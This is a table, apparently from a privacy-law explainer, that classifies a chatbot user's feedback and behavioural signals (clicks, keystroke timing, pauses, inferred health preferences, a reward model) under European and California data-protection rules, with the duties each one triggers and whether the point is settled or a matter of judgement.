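| Signal | Likely legal status | Resulting duty | Settled or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate click on Nora's account | Personal data; personal information in California | Notice, a legal ground in Europe, access, objection | Status settled; legitimate interests as the ground is judgement |
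| Thumbs up, stored with her health question | Personal data, including health data | Explicit consent to train on it in Europe; risk assessment in California if the company analyses her health | Health status settled; whether the click itself can be consent is judgement |
| Deleted sentence about her father | Personal data about both; health data if he is identifiable | Consent to capture it for training; an exception under Article 9 | Status settled; applying the device rule to scripts is judgement |
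| Raw key times, collected for training | Personal data; biometric status doubtful in Europe | Consent to capture them; a notice that names them | Judgement |
| Typing template, to detect account sharing | Biometric data in Europe and California | Explicit consent in Europe; notice and a risk assessment in California | Judgement in Europe, because verification may not count; clearer in California |
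| Seven-second pause, matched to "Parkinson's" | Health data | Separate it from the text, or get explicit consent | Judgement, with strong support in the case law |
| "Prefers not to read about Parkinson's", saved to her profile | Personal data and probably health data; a disclosable inference in California | Access and correction; in Europe also explicit consent | Access settled in Europe; the rest is judgement |
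| Preference label without her text or any code | Probably anonymous | Keep evidence that nobody can link it back | Judgement |
| General reward model | Depends on testing | Document attacks on the model; consider retraining after an erasure request | Judgement |
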